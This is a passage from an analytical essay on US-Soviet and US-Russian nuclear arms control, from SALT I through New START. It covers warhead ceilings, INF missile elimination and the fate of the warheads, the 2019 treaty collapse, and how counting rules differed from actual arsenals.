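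It is less clear that SALT I pushed either country towards MIRVs. The American warhead total rose from 5,239 in 1970 to 10,090 in 1975, but the Air Force and Navy were already deploying the new missiles before Nixon went to Moscow and would have done so without an agreement. The Soviet case is less certain. After 1972 the Soviet Union could not add silos, so the main way to add warheads on land was to put more on each missile, and Soviet MIRVs first appear in the count in 1975. But the Soviet Union was five years behind its rival in an important weapon and would very likely have built it anyway. On this evidence, SALT I failed to stop the growth in warheads, and the only displacement the agreement itself arranged was the exchange of old launchers for submarine tubes.

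### What SALT II added

When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both governments announced they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. President Carter and Brezhnev signed the replacement in Vienna in June 1979.

SALT II gave both countries the same limits and counted bombers. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* set an overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total each side could have:

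- 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, taken together;
- of those, 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles;
- of those, 820 launchers for MIRVed missiles on land.

The treaty also limited warheads per missile. Neither country could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Each could introduce one new type of land-based missile, with no more than ten warheads. Submarine missiles could carry up to 14 warheads each, and bombers could carry an average of up to 28 cruise missiles per aircraft.

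Neither side could see inside the other's missiles, so the negotiators counted by type. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher built for that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it held. This method relied on each side monitoring the other's test flights. President Reagan later complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the data its missiles sent back during tests.

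SALT II limited both the number of missile launchers and the number of warheads per missile, but it set the limits high. At ten warheads on each of 820 land-based missiles and 14 on each of the remaining 380, a country could have 13,520 warheads on MIRVed missiles alone. The real maximum was lower because many existing types were limited to three, four or six warheads, but it was still well above the roughly 7,000 missile warheads that each country had in 1980.

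Reagan's main objection to SALT II, in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986), was that it "codified major arms buildups rather than reductions". He pointed out that at the signing the United States had 550 land-based MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union about 600, and the treaty allowed each side 820. Soviet missile warheads had since risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000.

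A separate document, the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979), covered ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles. Neither side could deploy such missiles with a range of more than 600 km, but both could continue testing them with single warheads, and the ban would end on 31 December 1981. The United States was still developing both kinds, so it gave up very little by waiting.

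The two governments observed most of SALT II without ratifying it, but they did not carry out the reduction to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. Norris and Cochran list 2,545 for the Soviet Union at the end of 1980 and 2,538 at the end of 1985. A few dozen of these were on old submarines that the treaty would not have counted, but ratification would still have obliged Moscow to scrap more than 200.

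### Evidence that the ceilings did bind

The simplest argument for SALT I is that the Soviet Union stopped building silos. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an official American history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, says the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year during the negotiations. At that rate it would have had a thousand more by 1977. Instead, its land-based launchers peaked at 1,587 in 1973 and then declined.

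Soviet deployment was already slowing before the freeze, however. The Soviet Union added 308 land-based launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. Soviet planners may have slowed down because they expected an agreement or because they had nearly as many silos as they wanted, but the deployment figures aren't enough to tell which. Garthoff, who is sympathetic to the SALT process, thinks the Interim Agreement "was not significant as an arms control measure", though he credits SALT with helping to stabilise the military balance.

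SALT II's ceiling on MIRVed missiles had a clearer effect on the United States. At the end of 1985 the country had 550 such missiles on land and 648 at sea, or 1,198 against a limit of 1,200. It stayed under the limit by dismantling a Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, as new Trident submarines entered service. The *Rayburn*'s 16 tubes would have brought the total to 1,214. Many officials wanted to put the boat in dry dock, where the Navy could have recovered it later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*, but Reagan decided to dismantle it. The Navy then turned it into a moored training ship for reactor crews, according to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997).

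The next Trident submarine, the *Nevada*, was due to begin sea trials in May 1986 with 24 more tubes. That would have put the United States 22 over the limit, according to a *Washington Post* figure cited in the Naval Submarine League's *In the News*. The administration first planned to disarm two more Poseidon submarines and keep them in "caretaker status", then decided to dismantle them, which removed 32 tubes and left the total at 1,190. Soviet satellites had to be able to photograph the empty tubes, so the Navy might leave their doors open for several days of clear weather, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking missiles out of Poseidons*.

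These two boats are weaker evidence than the *Rayburn*. Reagan said the Navy had long planned to retire them when their reactor fuel ran out, and that refuelling them would not have been worth the money. The limit seems to have affected what happened to them after retirement more than whether they were retired.

The United States stopped observing the combined ceiling of 1,320 in 1986. It had 1,190 MIRVed missiles, which left room for 130 bombers with cruise missiles. In May, Reagan announced that the Air Force would equip a 131st bomber without scrapping anything to compensate, and the United States passed the limit that November.

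In July 1986, a British minister told Parliament that the government understood the Soviet Union to be withdrawing older weapons as it deployed new ones, to stay within the SALT limits. She said she knew of no American claim that the Soviet Union had broken the launcher ceilings (Hansard, 1986). Reagan's accusations concerned other matters, chiefly the encryption, a radar that he said broke the ABM Treaty, and the SS-25, which he considered a forbidden second new type of land-based missile.

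Norris and Cochran's figures fit the British answer. The Soviet Union had about 600 MIRVed missiles on land when Brezhnev signed SALT II. By 1984 it had 818, two below the ceiling, and the number stopped rising. The warheads on all its land-based missiles also levelled off, at 6,420 in 1984 and 6,450 in 1989. A treaty that limits both launchers and warheads per launcher should have this effect, but part of the levelling may come from Norris and Cochran's method, since they sometimes used the treaty limits to estimate how many warheads a missile carried.

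From 1984 to 1989 the Soviet Union added about 1,000 warheads at sea and about 670 on bombers, but only 30 on land. Some of this growth may have been displacement from land, but submarines and bombers take many years to design and build, so Soviet planners must have started most of these programmes well before the land-based force reached its limit. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, judges in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that SALT II limited Soviet MIRVs "only moderately".

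Growth in warheads slowed. The Soviet total rose by about 610 a year from 1972 to 1980 and by about 510 a year from 1980 to 1985, and the American total hardly changed between 1975 and 1983. But the American pause began when the Air Force finished installing its 550 Minuteman IIIs, four years before SALT II. No limit on warheads was in force then, so the completed programme explains the pause better than a treaty does.

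Neither government seems to have wanted many more MIRVed missiles than SALT II had allowed. The American promise to keep to the ceilings ended in November 1986, but neither side then built past them. At the end of 1989 the United States had 1,142 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union had 766 on land, both fewer than before. This is only a rough test, because three years is a short time in which to build submarines, and both governments were by then negotiating START I and had reason to hold back.

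## The INF Treaty destroyed missiles and left the warheads

The SALT agreements capped what each side could build. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, made both countries destroy missiles they had recently deployed. It let them keep the warheads and covered only ground-launched missiles. The treaty is therefore the hardest case for either side of the argument about displacement.

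### What the two governments gave up

The treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads that the Soviet Union began deploying in 1977. It could reach most of western Europe but not the United States, and some European governments doubted that an American president would "trade New York for Bonn", as the saying went. In December 1979 NATO decided to base 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries, starting in 1983, and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, few people expected Moscow to give up the SS-20 altogether, but Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987.

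The treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. Missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991. Of these, 846 were American and 1,846 were Soviet, including 654 SS-20s.

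Only about half of those missiles had been deployed. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the figures the two sides exchanged for November 1987, when 429 American and 857 Soviet missiles were at operating bases and the rest were in storage or otherwise not deployed. The treaty also stopped NATO from adding the 208 cruise missiles it still planned to install. It did not cover West Germany's 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles. Richter thinks there would have been no agreement without that promise.

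The ban applied worldwide, which mattered a great deal because the SS-20 was carried on a truck and could be moved easily. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev had offered to remove the SS-20s from Europe and keep 33 in Asia, while the United States kept 100 missiles at home. *Implications of the INF Treaty* (Arkin, Norris and Cochran, 1987) counted 441 SS-20 launchers, 171 of them east of the Urals. If the treaty had covered only Europe, Soviet crews could have moved the other 270 east and brought them back in a crisis. The worldwide ban removed that option, so the treaty did very well at preventing displacement in the narrowest sense, moving the same missile to another place.

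The effect on warheads was smaller. Arkin and his colleagues counted at least 1,595 Soviet warheads and 396 American ones on the missiles concerned:

- Soviet: 441 SS-20s × 3 warheads, plus 112 on the older SS-4 and about 160 on shorter-range missiles = 1,595
- American: 108 Pershing IIs and 288 cruise missiles × 1 warhead = 396

They estimated that this was about 4 per cent of the two arsenals. It is closer to 3 per cent of the mid-1980s world peak of 70,000 warheads. They also wrote of warheads "to be destroyed", but the treaty did not require that.

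### Where the warheads went

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required crews to burn or blow up the rocket stages of a Pershing II, crush its nose section and cut its launch truck in half. They had to cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. But before a missile reached the place of destruction, both countries were allowed to remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" from their own missiles and use them in any weapon the treaty did not ban.

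Some scientists objected at once. On the day of the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit : Warheads to Survive Treaty's Ratification* quoted Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify warhead destruction. He called the omission of warheads "a vacuum begging to be filled". Robert Alvarez of the Environmental Policy Institute said that if START then halved both sides' long-range weapons, the Pentagon would be "awash in plutonium" and could make new weapons that neither treaty covered.

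Alvarez had good reason to expect recycling. The United States had produced no new uranium for weapons since 1964 and had cut plutonium production sharply since the 1970s, so it was already maintaining its arsenal partly by reusing material from old warheads. Von Hippel accepted that a rule requiring both sides to destroy warheads would achieve little if they could keep making material for new ones. He wanted the United States to pause its plans for more production and negotiate a permanent ban. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union could outproduce the United States and that the planned American arsenal needed the extra material.

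The fate of the Pershing II's warhead, the W85, largely matched Alvarez's prediction. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that the United States rebuilt the W85s as a version of the B61 bomb, the B61-10, and sent them back to Europe. A warhead that had left Germany because a treaty banned its missile could thus return under a fighter aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA’s New Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* dates the bomb's move into the inactive stockpile to 2006 and its retirement to September 2016, 25 years after the last Pershing II was destroyed.

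The warhead clearly moved from a banned weapon to a permitted one, but this did not lead to more American bombs in Europe, which fell from about 1,400 in 1987 to between 100 and 120 now. The move also made the warhead less useful for a surprise attack. In *After the INF Treaty*, Ryan (2017), a retired American general who served in Berlin at the end of the Cold War, estimates that the missiles of the 1980s let either side hit cities and bases across Europe in under ten minutes. A fighter takes much longer and can turn back. General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander who opposed the treaty, conceded that relying on aircraft helped stability, because "you can always call them back in case you have made a mistake". The preamble to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) gives "strengthening strategic stability" as the treaty's objective, and by that standard the conversion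 was an improvement.

After the treaty, the armed forces kept the cruise missile's warhead, the W84, only in depots in the United States. Its makers finished the last of about 400 in 1988, when the treaty had already made it redundant. Kristensen wrote in 2010 that the W84 had more safety and security features than any other American warhead. The government retired it in 2006 and 2007 and began dismantling it in 2010, but kept open the possibility of reusing its components.

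When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, Frank Miller, a former White House arms control official, named the W84 as one possible warhead for a new missile, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018). *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an annual survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the government has now dismantled all the W84s, after about 15 years of work. The United States therefore took more than 35 years from the treaty's signing to dispose of warheads that it never used in another weapon.

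Much less is known about what happened to the Soviet warheads, because the treaty had no provision for counting, checking or dismantling them. Arming all 654 SS-20s would have taken 1,962 warheads, but in 1987 American analysts did not know how many spares existed. Soviet engineers could have fitted the warheads to other missiles, stored them or recycled the material, all of which the treaty allowed.

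### What NATO planned instead

NATO could assign the eliminated missiles' role to other weapons without reusing their warheads. Its doctrine of "flexible response" relied on a series of escalating nuclear threats, from battlefield artillery shells to American long-range missiles, and some planners thought the treaty would leave a gap in the series. In 1987 officials in Washington and at NATO headquarters were already discussing replacements. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty to Bring Pressure for New NATO Arms* listed sea-launched cruise missiles, a new air-launched cruise missile and a longer-range version of Lance, a battlefield missile that could fly about 120 km.

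Arkin and his colleagues found that the United States had already assigned more than 2,000 nuclear weapons outside Europe to NATO's plans. About 400 were warheads on Poseidon submarines in the Mediterranean, and another 360 were bombs on aircraft carriers. Others were in American depots, ready to be shipped to Europe in a crisis. One suggestion was to commit another missile submarine. Harold Brown, Carter's former defence secretary, proposed converting old Poseidon submarines to carry cruise missiles. Arkin and his colleagues doubted that NATO would rely much more on weapons at sea, partly because that would amount to admitting that nuclear weapons did not have to be in Europe to deter an attack there. They expected NATO to focus on aircraft, which attracted fewer protests than missiles.

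It was harder to win support for a new Lance missile. NATO wanted a range of at least 250 km, well below the 500 km at which the treaty's ban began. But most of the places the missile could hit were in East or West Germany, and the West German government wanted talks on limiting such missiles. Congress had also forbidden the US Army to develop a nuclear version of its preferred replacement.

President George H. W. Bush cancelled most of the new weapons in this programme in 1990 and 1991. Communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe in 1989, which removed the purpose of a missile aimed at East Germany and Poland.

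| What NATO wanted in 1987 | What had happened by the end of 1991 |
|---|---|
| A longer-range Lance | Bush cancelled it in May 1990 |
| A new nuclear shell for 155 mm artillery | Bush cancelled it in May 1990 |
| A nuclear missile for fighter aircraft | Bush cancelled it in September 1991 |
| More reliance on sea-launched cruise missiles | Bush ordered nuclear ones off ships and submarines in September 1991 |
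| More capable nuclear fighters | New F-16s and Tornados replaced older aircraft, under plans made before the treaty |

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Cruise Missiles* (2015) notes that Moscow made the same commitment about cruise missiles at sea in the 1991 and 1992 exchange of promises, which also removed most short-range weapons. So NATO officials planned to compensate for the treaty, but their governments mostly did not. That was probably due more to the end of the Cold War than to the treaty. If Soviet troops had stayed in East Germany, NATO would probably have gone ahead with at least some of the new weapons.

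The other fear in 1987 was that both sides would aim their long-range missiles at the targets the banned ones had covered. Nobody in the American government claimed the treaty prevented this. When senators asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union could still hit Europe, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci replied that it could retarget its strategic missiles "with some disruption to their programming", and that the United States could do the same. Henry Kissinger told the senators that Soviet long-range missiles and aircraft could do everything the SS-20 did.

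Weapon counts cannot settle whether this happened, because they don't record where missiles are aimed. They can show whether the Soviet Union built extra long-range missiles for this purpose. On land it seems not to have done so, since the number of warheads on its land-based long-range missiles barely increased between 1984 and 1989. The SS-25, a new long-range missile carried on a truck, does look like a substitute for the SS-20, because it came from a plant that had reportedly made SS-20 parts and the Soviet Union deployed some of them at former SS-20 bases. But the Soviet Union had begun moving SS-20 units out to make room for the SS-25 in 1984, three years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have been the reason.

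### Ships, trucks and the collapse of 2019

The treaty banned missiles based on where they were launched from, so the same cruise missile could be legal on a ship and illegal on a truck. The disputes that ended the treaty were largely about this difference.

The negotiators had needed a way to test naval and air-launched missiles on land, so they allowed each side to fire them at any range from a fixed launcher used only for tests. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how he thought Russia had exploited this rule to develop the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a truck-mounted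 missile with a range the treaty banned.

The two-part testing helps explain why the accusation took so long. American intelligence saw the first tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress that the government learned only later in the series that the missile was for use on land. The Obama administration raised the accusation with Moscow in 2013 and made it public in July 2014. Russia apparently began deploying the missiles in December 2016, and by late 2018 the United States said Russia had several battalions of them. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation that December.

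Russia first denied that there was such a missile, then said it was an improved version of a legal one. It said the missile had flown less than 480 km in a test at maximum range in September 2017. Its maximum range was difficult to check. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which observers can't determine by watching a single flight.

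Press reports have linked the 9M729 to the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired more than 1,500 km into Syria in 2015. Ryan cites a *New York Times* report that Russia had converted the Kalibr for launch from land. The Congressional Research Service treats the link as speculation. It also doubts the theory that Russia had merely tested a naval missile from the wrong launcher, because American officials had collected evidence over many tests and always described a missile designed for launch from land.

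Russia had its own complaint, about a missile defence site in Romania that the United States declared operational in May 2016. The interceptors there sit in the Mk-41, a launcher that the US Navy also uses on ships to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the treaty banned Tomahawk launchers on land. American officials answered that the version in Romania lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk.

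Ryan thought Russia had clearly broken the treaty if the reports were right, but he did not think this answer was good enough. The treaty dealt with missiles, launchers and supporting equipment separately, so a launcher that could physically fire a banned missile might be illegal even without the right software. He suggested permanent, visible changes to the launchers in Romania so that inspectors or satellites could tell them from the naval kind. The Congressional Research Service argued instead that a launcher became illegal only by launching a ground-launched cruise missile, and that nobody had ever fired one from a Mk-41 on land. It conceded that the definitions were "somewhat circular", and like Ryan it thought the United States might do well to take extra steps to reassure Russia.

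Ryan wrote that both countries seemed to have brought a naval capability ashore, Russia by deploying a missile and the United States by installing a launcher that might be able to fire one. Russia's case was more serious because it had tested and deployed a weapon, while the American capability was, in his words, "unintended and untested".

In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly distances the treaty prohibited, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused because they could not determine a missile's range by looking at it, and they demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. The United States announced its withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

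Basing was one reason among several. Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles in the banned range. Russian officials had said since 2007 that the treaty kept them from having weapons that their neighbours had. In October 2017 Putin said the treaty had in effect been "unilateral disarmament" for the Soviet Union, because the Americans had kept sea- and air-launched missiles that Moscow lacked. He said the balance was restored now that Russia had such missiles too.

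His remark is the closest to an admission that the treaty shifted Russian effort to sea and air. His account of the history is doubtful, because Arkin and his colleagues reported that two Soviet land-attack cruise missiles for the navy were ready to deploy in 1987, before the treaty was signed. Russia would probably have built naval cruise missiles anyway. The ban did make them more valuable, because for thirty years they were the only cruise missiles of that range that either country could legally have outside its air force.

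### Intermediate-range missiles since 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 km from a Mk-41 launcher on an island off California. The test showed that Russia's worry about the hardware had some basis, though it did not show that the launchers in Romania could have done the same as installed. The US Army has since put the Tomahawk on a truck-drawn launcher called Typhon, and it sent one to the Philippines in April 2024. Typhon's missiles are conventional, so the delivery vehicles that the treaty banned have returned without the nuclear warheads.

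Russia said after 2019 that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles on land unless the United States did so first. NATO governments thought Russia had already broken this promise by deploying the 9M729. In August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry said it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

By then Russia had used a new missile of this class in war. On 21 November 2024 it fired an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile with several warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warheads were not nuclear, though the missile can carry nuclear ones. The Pentagon said the Oreshnik was based on the RS-26, which had caused arguments while the treaty was in force.

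In 1988, senators had anticipated the problem with the RS-26. The treaty treated a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown. They asked whether the Soviet Union could therefore test a new missile once beyond 5,500 km, so that it counted as an intercontinental missile, and then test it only at shorter ranges. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that it could. The State Department later added that this would not work if the long flight used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, but it did not say whether Moscow agreed.

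The RS-26 followed nearly that course. It flew about 5,800 km in May 2012, just far enough to count as intercontinental, and then about 2,050 km in each of the next two tests. Russia called it an intercontinental missile, and the United States never declared it a violation. The shorter flights may have had an innocent purpose, because they ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tests its missile defence radars, and the missile was supposed to be good at evading defences. But if the Pentagon is right that the Oreshnik is based on the RS-26, Russia developed the basis of an intermediate-range missile while the treaty was in force, by testing it as a long-range one.

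At the end of December 2025, Russia announced that its Oreshnik missile was on duty in Belarus, from where it can reach most of Europe, as the SS-20 once could. A few days later, in January 2026, Russia fired an Oreshnik at western Ukraine. Public evidence is inconclusive on whether Russia has also moved nuclear warheads to Belarus.

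## Counted and actual warheads from START I to New START

The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles but not their warheads. The START treaties were the first to cap the total number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. SALT II had capped the number each missile could carry.

A treaty that caps total warheads needs a counting rule, which sets how many warheads each missile or bomber is treated as carrying. The resulting total, called accountable warheads, can be well above or below the number actually carried. Governments usually quoted accountable warheads when they announced cuts, so a change in the counting rule could look like a reduction in weapons.

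### START I

START I gave each side seven years from December 1994 to come down to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 accountable warheads. The treaty text, in the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, sets narrower limits inside the 6,000:

- 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles;
- of those, 1,540 on "heavy" land-based missiles;
- also within the 4,900, 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles.

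Only the Soviet Union had heavy missiles, 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each. START I allowed it 154, which halved the force that most worried American planners.

For missiles, the negotiators kept SALT II's method of counting by type. They assumed that every launcher held a missile and that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads. They listed the number for each type in a shared database. For most types, it was the largest number the missile had carried in tests.

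They also guarded against an obvious trick. A country could test a big new missile with one warhead, have it counted as one, and fill it up later. The treaty therefore set a minimum for most new types, based on throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry towards its target:

$$\text{minimum count} = \frac{0.4 \times \text{throw-weight}}{\text{weight of the lightest warhead tested on it}}$$

The result was rounded down. A new missile that could lift 2,000 kg, tested with a 150 kg warhead, would count as carrying at least five warheads even if it had only flown with one.

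Bombers got a large discount. The capacities below are from the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

| Type of bomber | Counted as | Could carry |
|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range cruise missiles | 10 | up to 20 |
| Soviet, with long-range cruise missiles | 8 | up to 16 |
| Either side's, with only bombs and short-range missiles | 1 | 16 or more |

The discount was an American idea. Steven Pifer, a retired American diplomat, writes in *New START* (2010) that the United States had sought special treatment for bombers for about 40 years because it thought them the least destabilising of the three forces. He explains that bombers are slower than missiles, can turn back, and have to get past air defences that no treaty limits.

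Norris and Cochran (1990), in *Making A Virtue of Necessity*, worked out what the discount could do. They projected the American bomber force for 1998, when they expected the cuts to be complete:

| | Counted | Carried |
|---|---|---|
| 95 B-52Hs with cruise missiles | 950 | 1,900 |
| 97 B-1Bs | 97 | 1,550 |
| 36 B-2s | 36 | 648 |
| All bombers | 1,083 | 4,098 |
| Missile warheads | 4,824 | 4,824 |
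| Total | 5,907 | 8,922 |

The United States could therefore keep nearly 9,000 warheads under a limit of 6,000. The Soviet Union gained less because it had fewer bombers. Its 6,888 warheads counted as 5,983. American officials advertised a 50 per cent cut, but Norris and Cochran calculated that the two arsenals would fall by 31 per cent, from about 23,300 warheads to 16,000.

The American arsenal shrank more than Norris and Cochran had forecast. They counted 11,974 strategic warheads in mid-1990 and expected a 25 per cent cut. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 8,309 at the end of December 2001, the month of START I's deadline. That figure includes stored warheads, so the number deployed must have been lower, and the fall was at least 31 per cent. Norris and Cochran mainly overestimated the bomber force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.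 and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* lists 20 B-2s in 1998, not the 36 they had forecast, and the Air Force later stopped assigning nuclear weapons to the B-1.

On the Soviet side, a later count by Norris and Cochran shows that warheads fell 36 per cent, from 11,252 at the end of 1990 to about 7,250 at the end of 1996, five years before START I's deadline for reductions.

START I therefore coincided with large real cuts. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had to cut its warheads by 43 per cent, from 10,563 in September 1990 to 6,000. At most 12 percentage points of that cut came from the bomber discount. The Soviet Union had to cut its warheads by 42 per cent, and most of that cut was real by 1996.

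The formula later began to overcount warheads instead. A launcher kept its full count until its owner destroyed it under the treaty's procedures, even if it was empty. In January 1998 Ukraine still had 932 accountable warheads, although it had sent all the real ones to Russia. The United States emptied its 50 MX silos by 2005 but did not destroy them, so they still counted as 500 warheads. Most Trident II submarine missiles counted as eight warheads each but carried fewer.

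By July 2009, according to Pifer, START I's formula counted more than 5,900 American warheads, when about 2,200 were deployed. It counted almost 3,900 Russian warheads, when most analysts thought the real number was 2,600 to 2,700. The formula was overstating the American force by about 3,700 warheads, after understating it by about 1,400 in 1990.

### START II

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. It would also have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including all SS-18s.

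The case for the ban rests on simple arithmetic. Norris and Cochran note that planners normally assign two warheads to certain targets to be sure of destroying them. If silos are among those targets, an attacker makes these trades:

| Missile in the silo | Warheads the attacker spends | Warheads destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 2 | 10 |
| Minuteman III with three warheads | 2 | 3 |
| Minuteman III with one warhead | 2 | 1 |

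Against single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses up more of its own force than it destroys. That gives it less reason to strike first.

Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* charts the force the United States planned under the June 1992 agreement that led to START II. The plan called for 500 warheads on 500 Minuteman missiles, 1,728 on 18 Trident submarines and 1,272 on bombers. Each submarine had 24 missile tubes, so each submarine missile would have carried four warheads.

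START II never took effect, so it never legally required any cuts. But the United States ended up with much the same land-based force as it would have had under the treaty. In 2001 the Air Force converted 150 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming to one warhead each. Once it was clear that START II would not take effect, officials considered keeping as many as 800 warheads on the 500 missiles. By 2010 the plan was again to put one warhead on each missile, and all 400 remaining missiles now carry one.

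Russia kept missiles with several warheads. Kristensen and Korda list 40 launchers for the SS-18 and 204 for the Yars, a newer missile that carries up to three warheads. START II would have eliminated the SS-18s and limited the other 284 land-based missiles to one warhead each. Russia now has about 892 warheads on those 284 missiles, roughly 600 more than it could have had if the treaty had not failed.

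### SORT

SORT, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, the range President George W. Bush had announced the year before. It set no limit on missiles or bombers and did not define "deployed".

Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, each government decided which warheads to count. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the weapons stored at its bomber bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because it did not keep them on the aircraft. A store of 300 bombs at a bomber base would have added 300 to the American total and nothing to the Russian one. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty almost two years earlier.

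The 2002 Moscow Treaty was loose, but it covered the steepest American reductions of the period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019), the State Department reported 1,968 deployed warheads in December 2009, which met the treaty's limit three years early.

Missile warheads are the clearest evidence of how much of this was real, because nobody disputes how to count them. START I allowed the United States 4,900 by its deadline in December 2001. The Natural Resources Defense Council put the US total that month at 5,362, including spares. By February 2011, the United States had about 1,650 warheads on missiles. On either starting figure, it had taken about two-thirds of its warheads off its missiles in just over nine years.

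The reduction in bomber weapons is less clear-cut. Kristensen, who directs the Federation of American Scientists' work on nuclear forces, wrote in 2010 that the Air Force had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. Under the American definition, a weapon no longer counted once it left the base, even if nobody had dismantled it.

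Russia's deployed warheads fell by a little over 60 per cent between 1996 and 2009. Those years span both START I and SORT, and the estimates are too rough to show how much of the fall came under each. Under its own definition, Russia probably also met SORT's limit early. Ploughshares' *The State of Russian Nuclear Disarmament* reproduces a 2009 estimate of 1,931 warheads on Russian missiles.

### New START and the bomber rule

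New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both governments had until February 2018 to comply.

New START dropped START I's narrower limits, so each country could divide its 1,550 warheads among land, sea and air as it liked. Pifer says this was because the Cold War was over, Russia's SS-18 missiles were ageing and the factory that had built them was now in Ukraine, and Russia had built fewer mobile missiles than the Americans once feared.

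For missiles, New START counted the warheads actually on board, which inspectors could check. The US Navy had a particular interest in this change because it puts different numbers of warheads on different Trident missiles, and a rule that gave every Trident the same number would have overcounted the warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry.

When the White House announced New START in March 2010, it said the new warhead limit was 30 per cent below SORT's. Kristensen replied that the treaty reduced the limit but not the number of warheads. He applied the treaty's counting rule to his estimates of the two countries' forces at the time, and found that about 2,100 American warheads would count as 1,650 and about 2,600 Russian warheads as 1,740.

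He gave only the totals, but the bomber numbers he published a year later, about 60 American aircraft with nuclear missions and 76 Russian ones, show roughly how they break down:

| Early 2010 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | 1,590 | 1,660 |
| Weapons for bombers | 510 | 940 |
| **Actual total** | **2,100** | **2,600** |
| Bombers, at one warhead each | 60 | 80 |
| **Total under New START** (missile warheads plus bombers) | **1,650** | **1,740** |
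| Warheads left out | 450 | 860 |

The number of weapons left out of the count is the number of bomber weapons minus the number of bombers. This is 510 − 60 = 450 for the United States and 940 − 80 = 860 for Russia. The total is 1,310, which Kristensen pointed out was more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined.

The rule had a practical defence. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would find none aboard. Counting actual loads, as the treaty did for missiles, would have counted every bomber as zero. The negotiators wanted bombers to count for something and settled on one warhead each, which Pifer concedes was "somewhat arbitrary". He notes that the rule resembles START I's discount for bombers, although the negotiators reached it by different reasoning.

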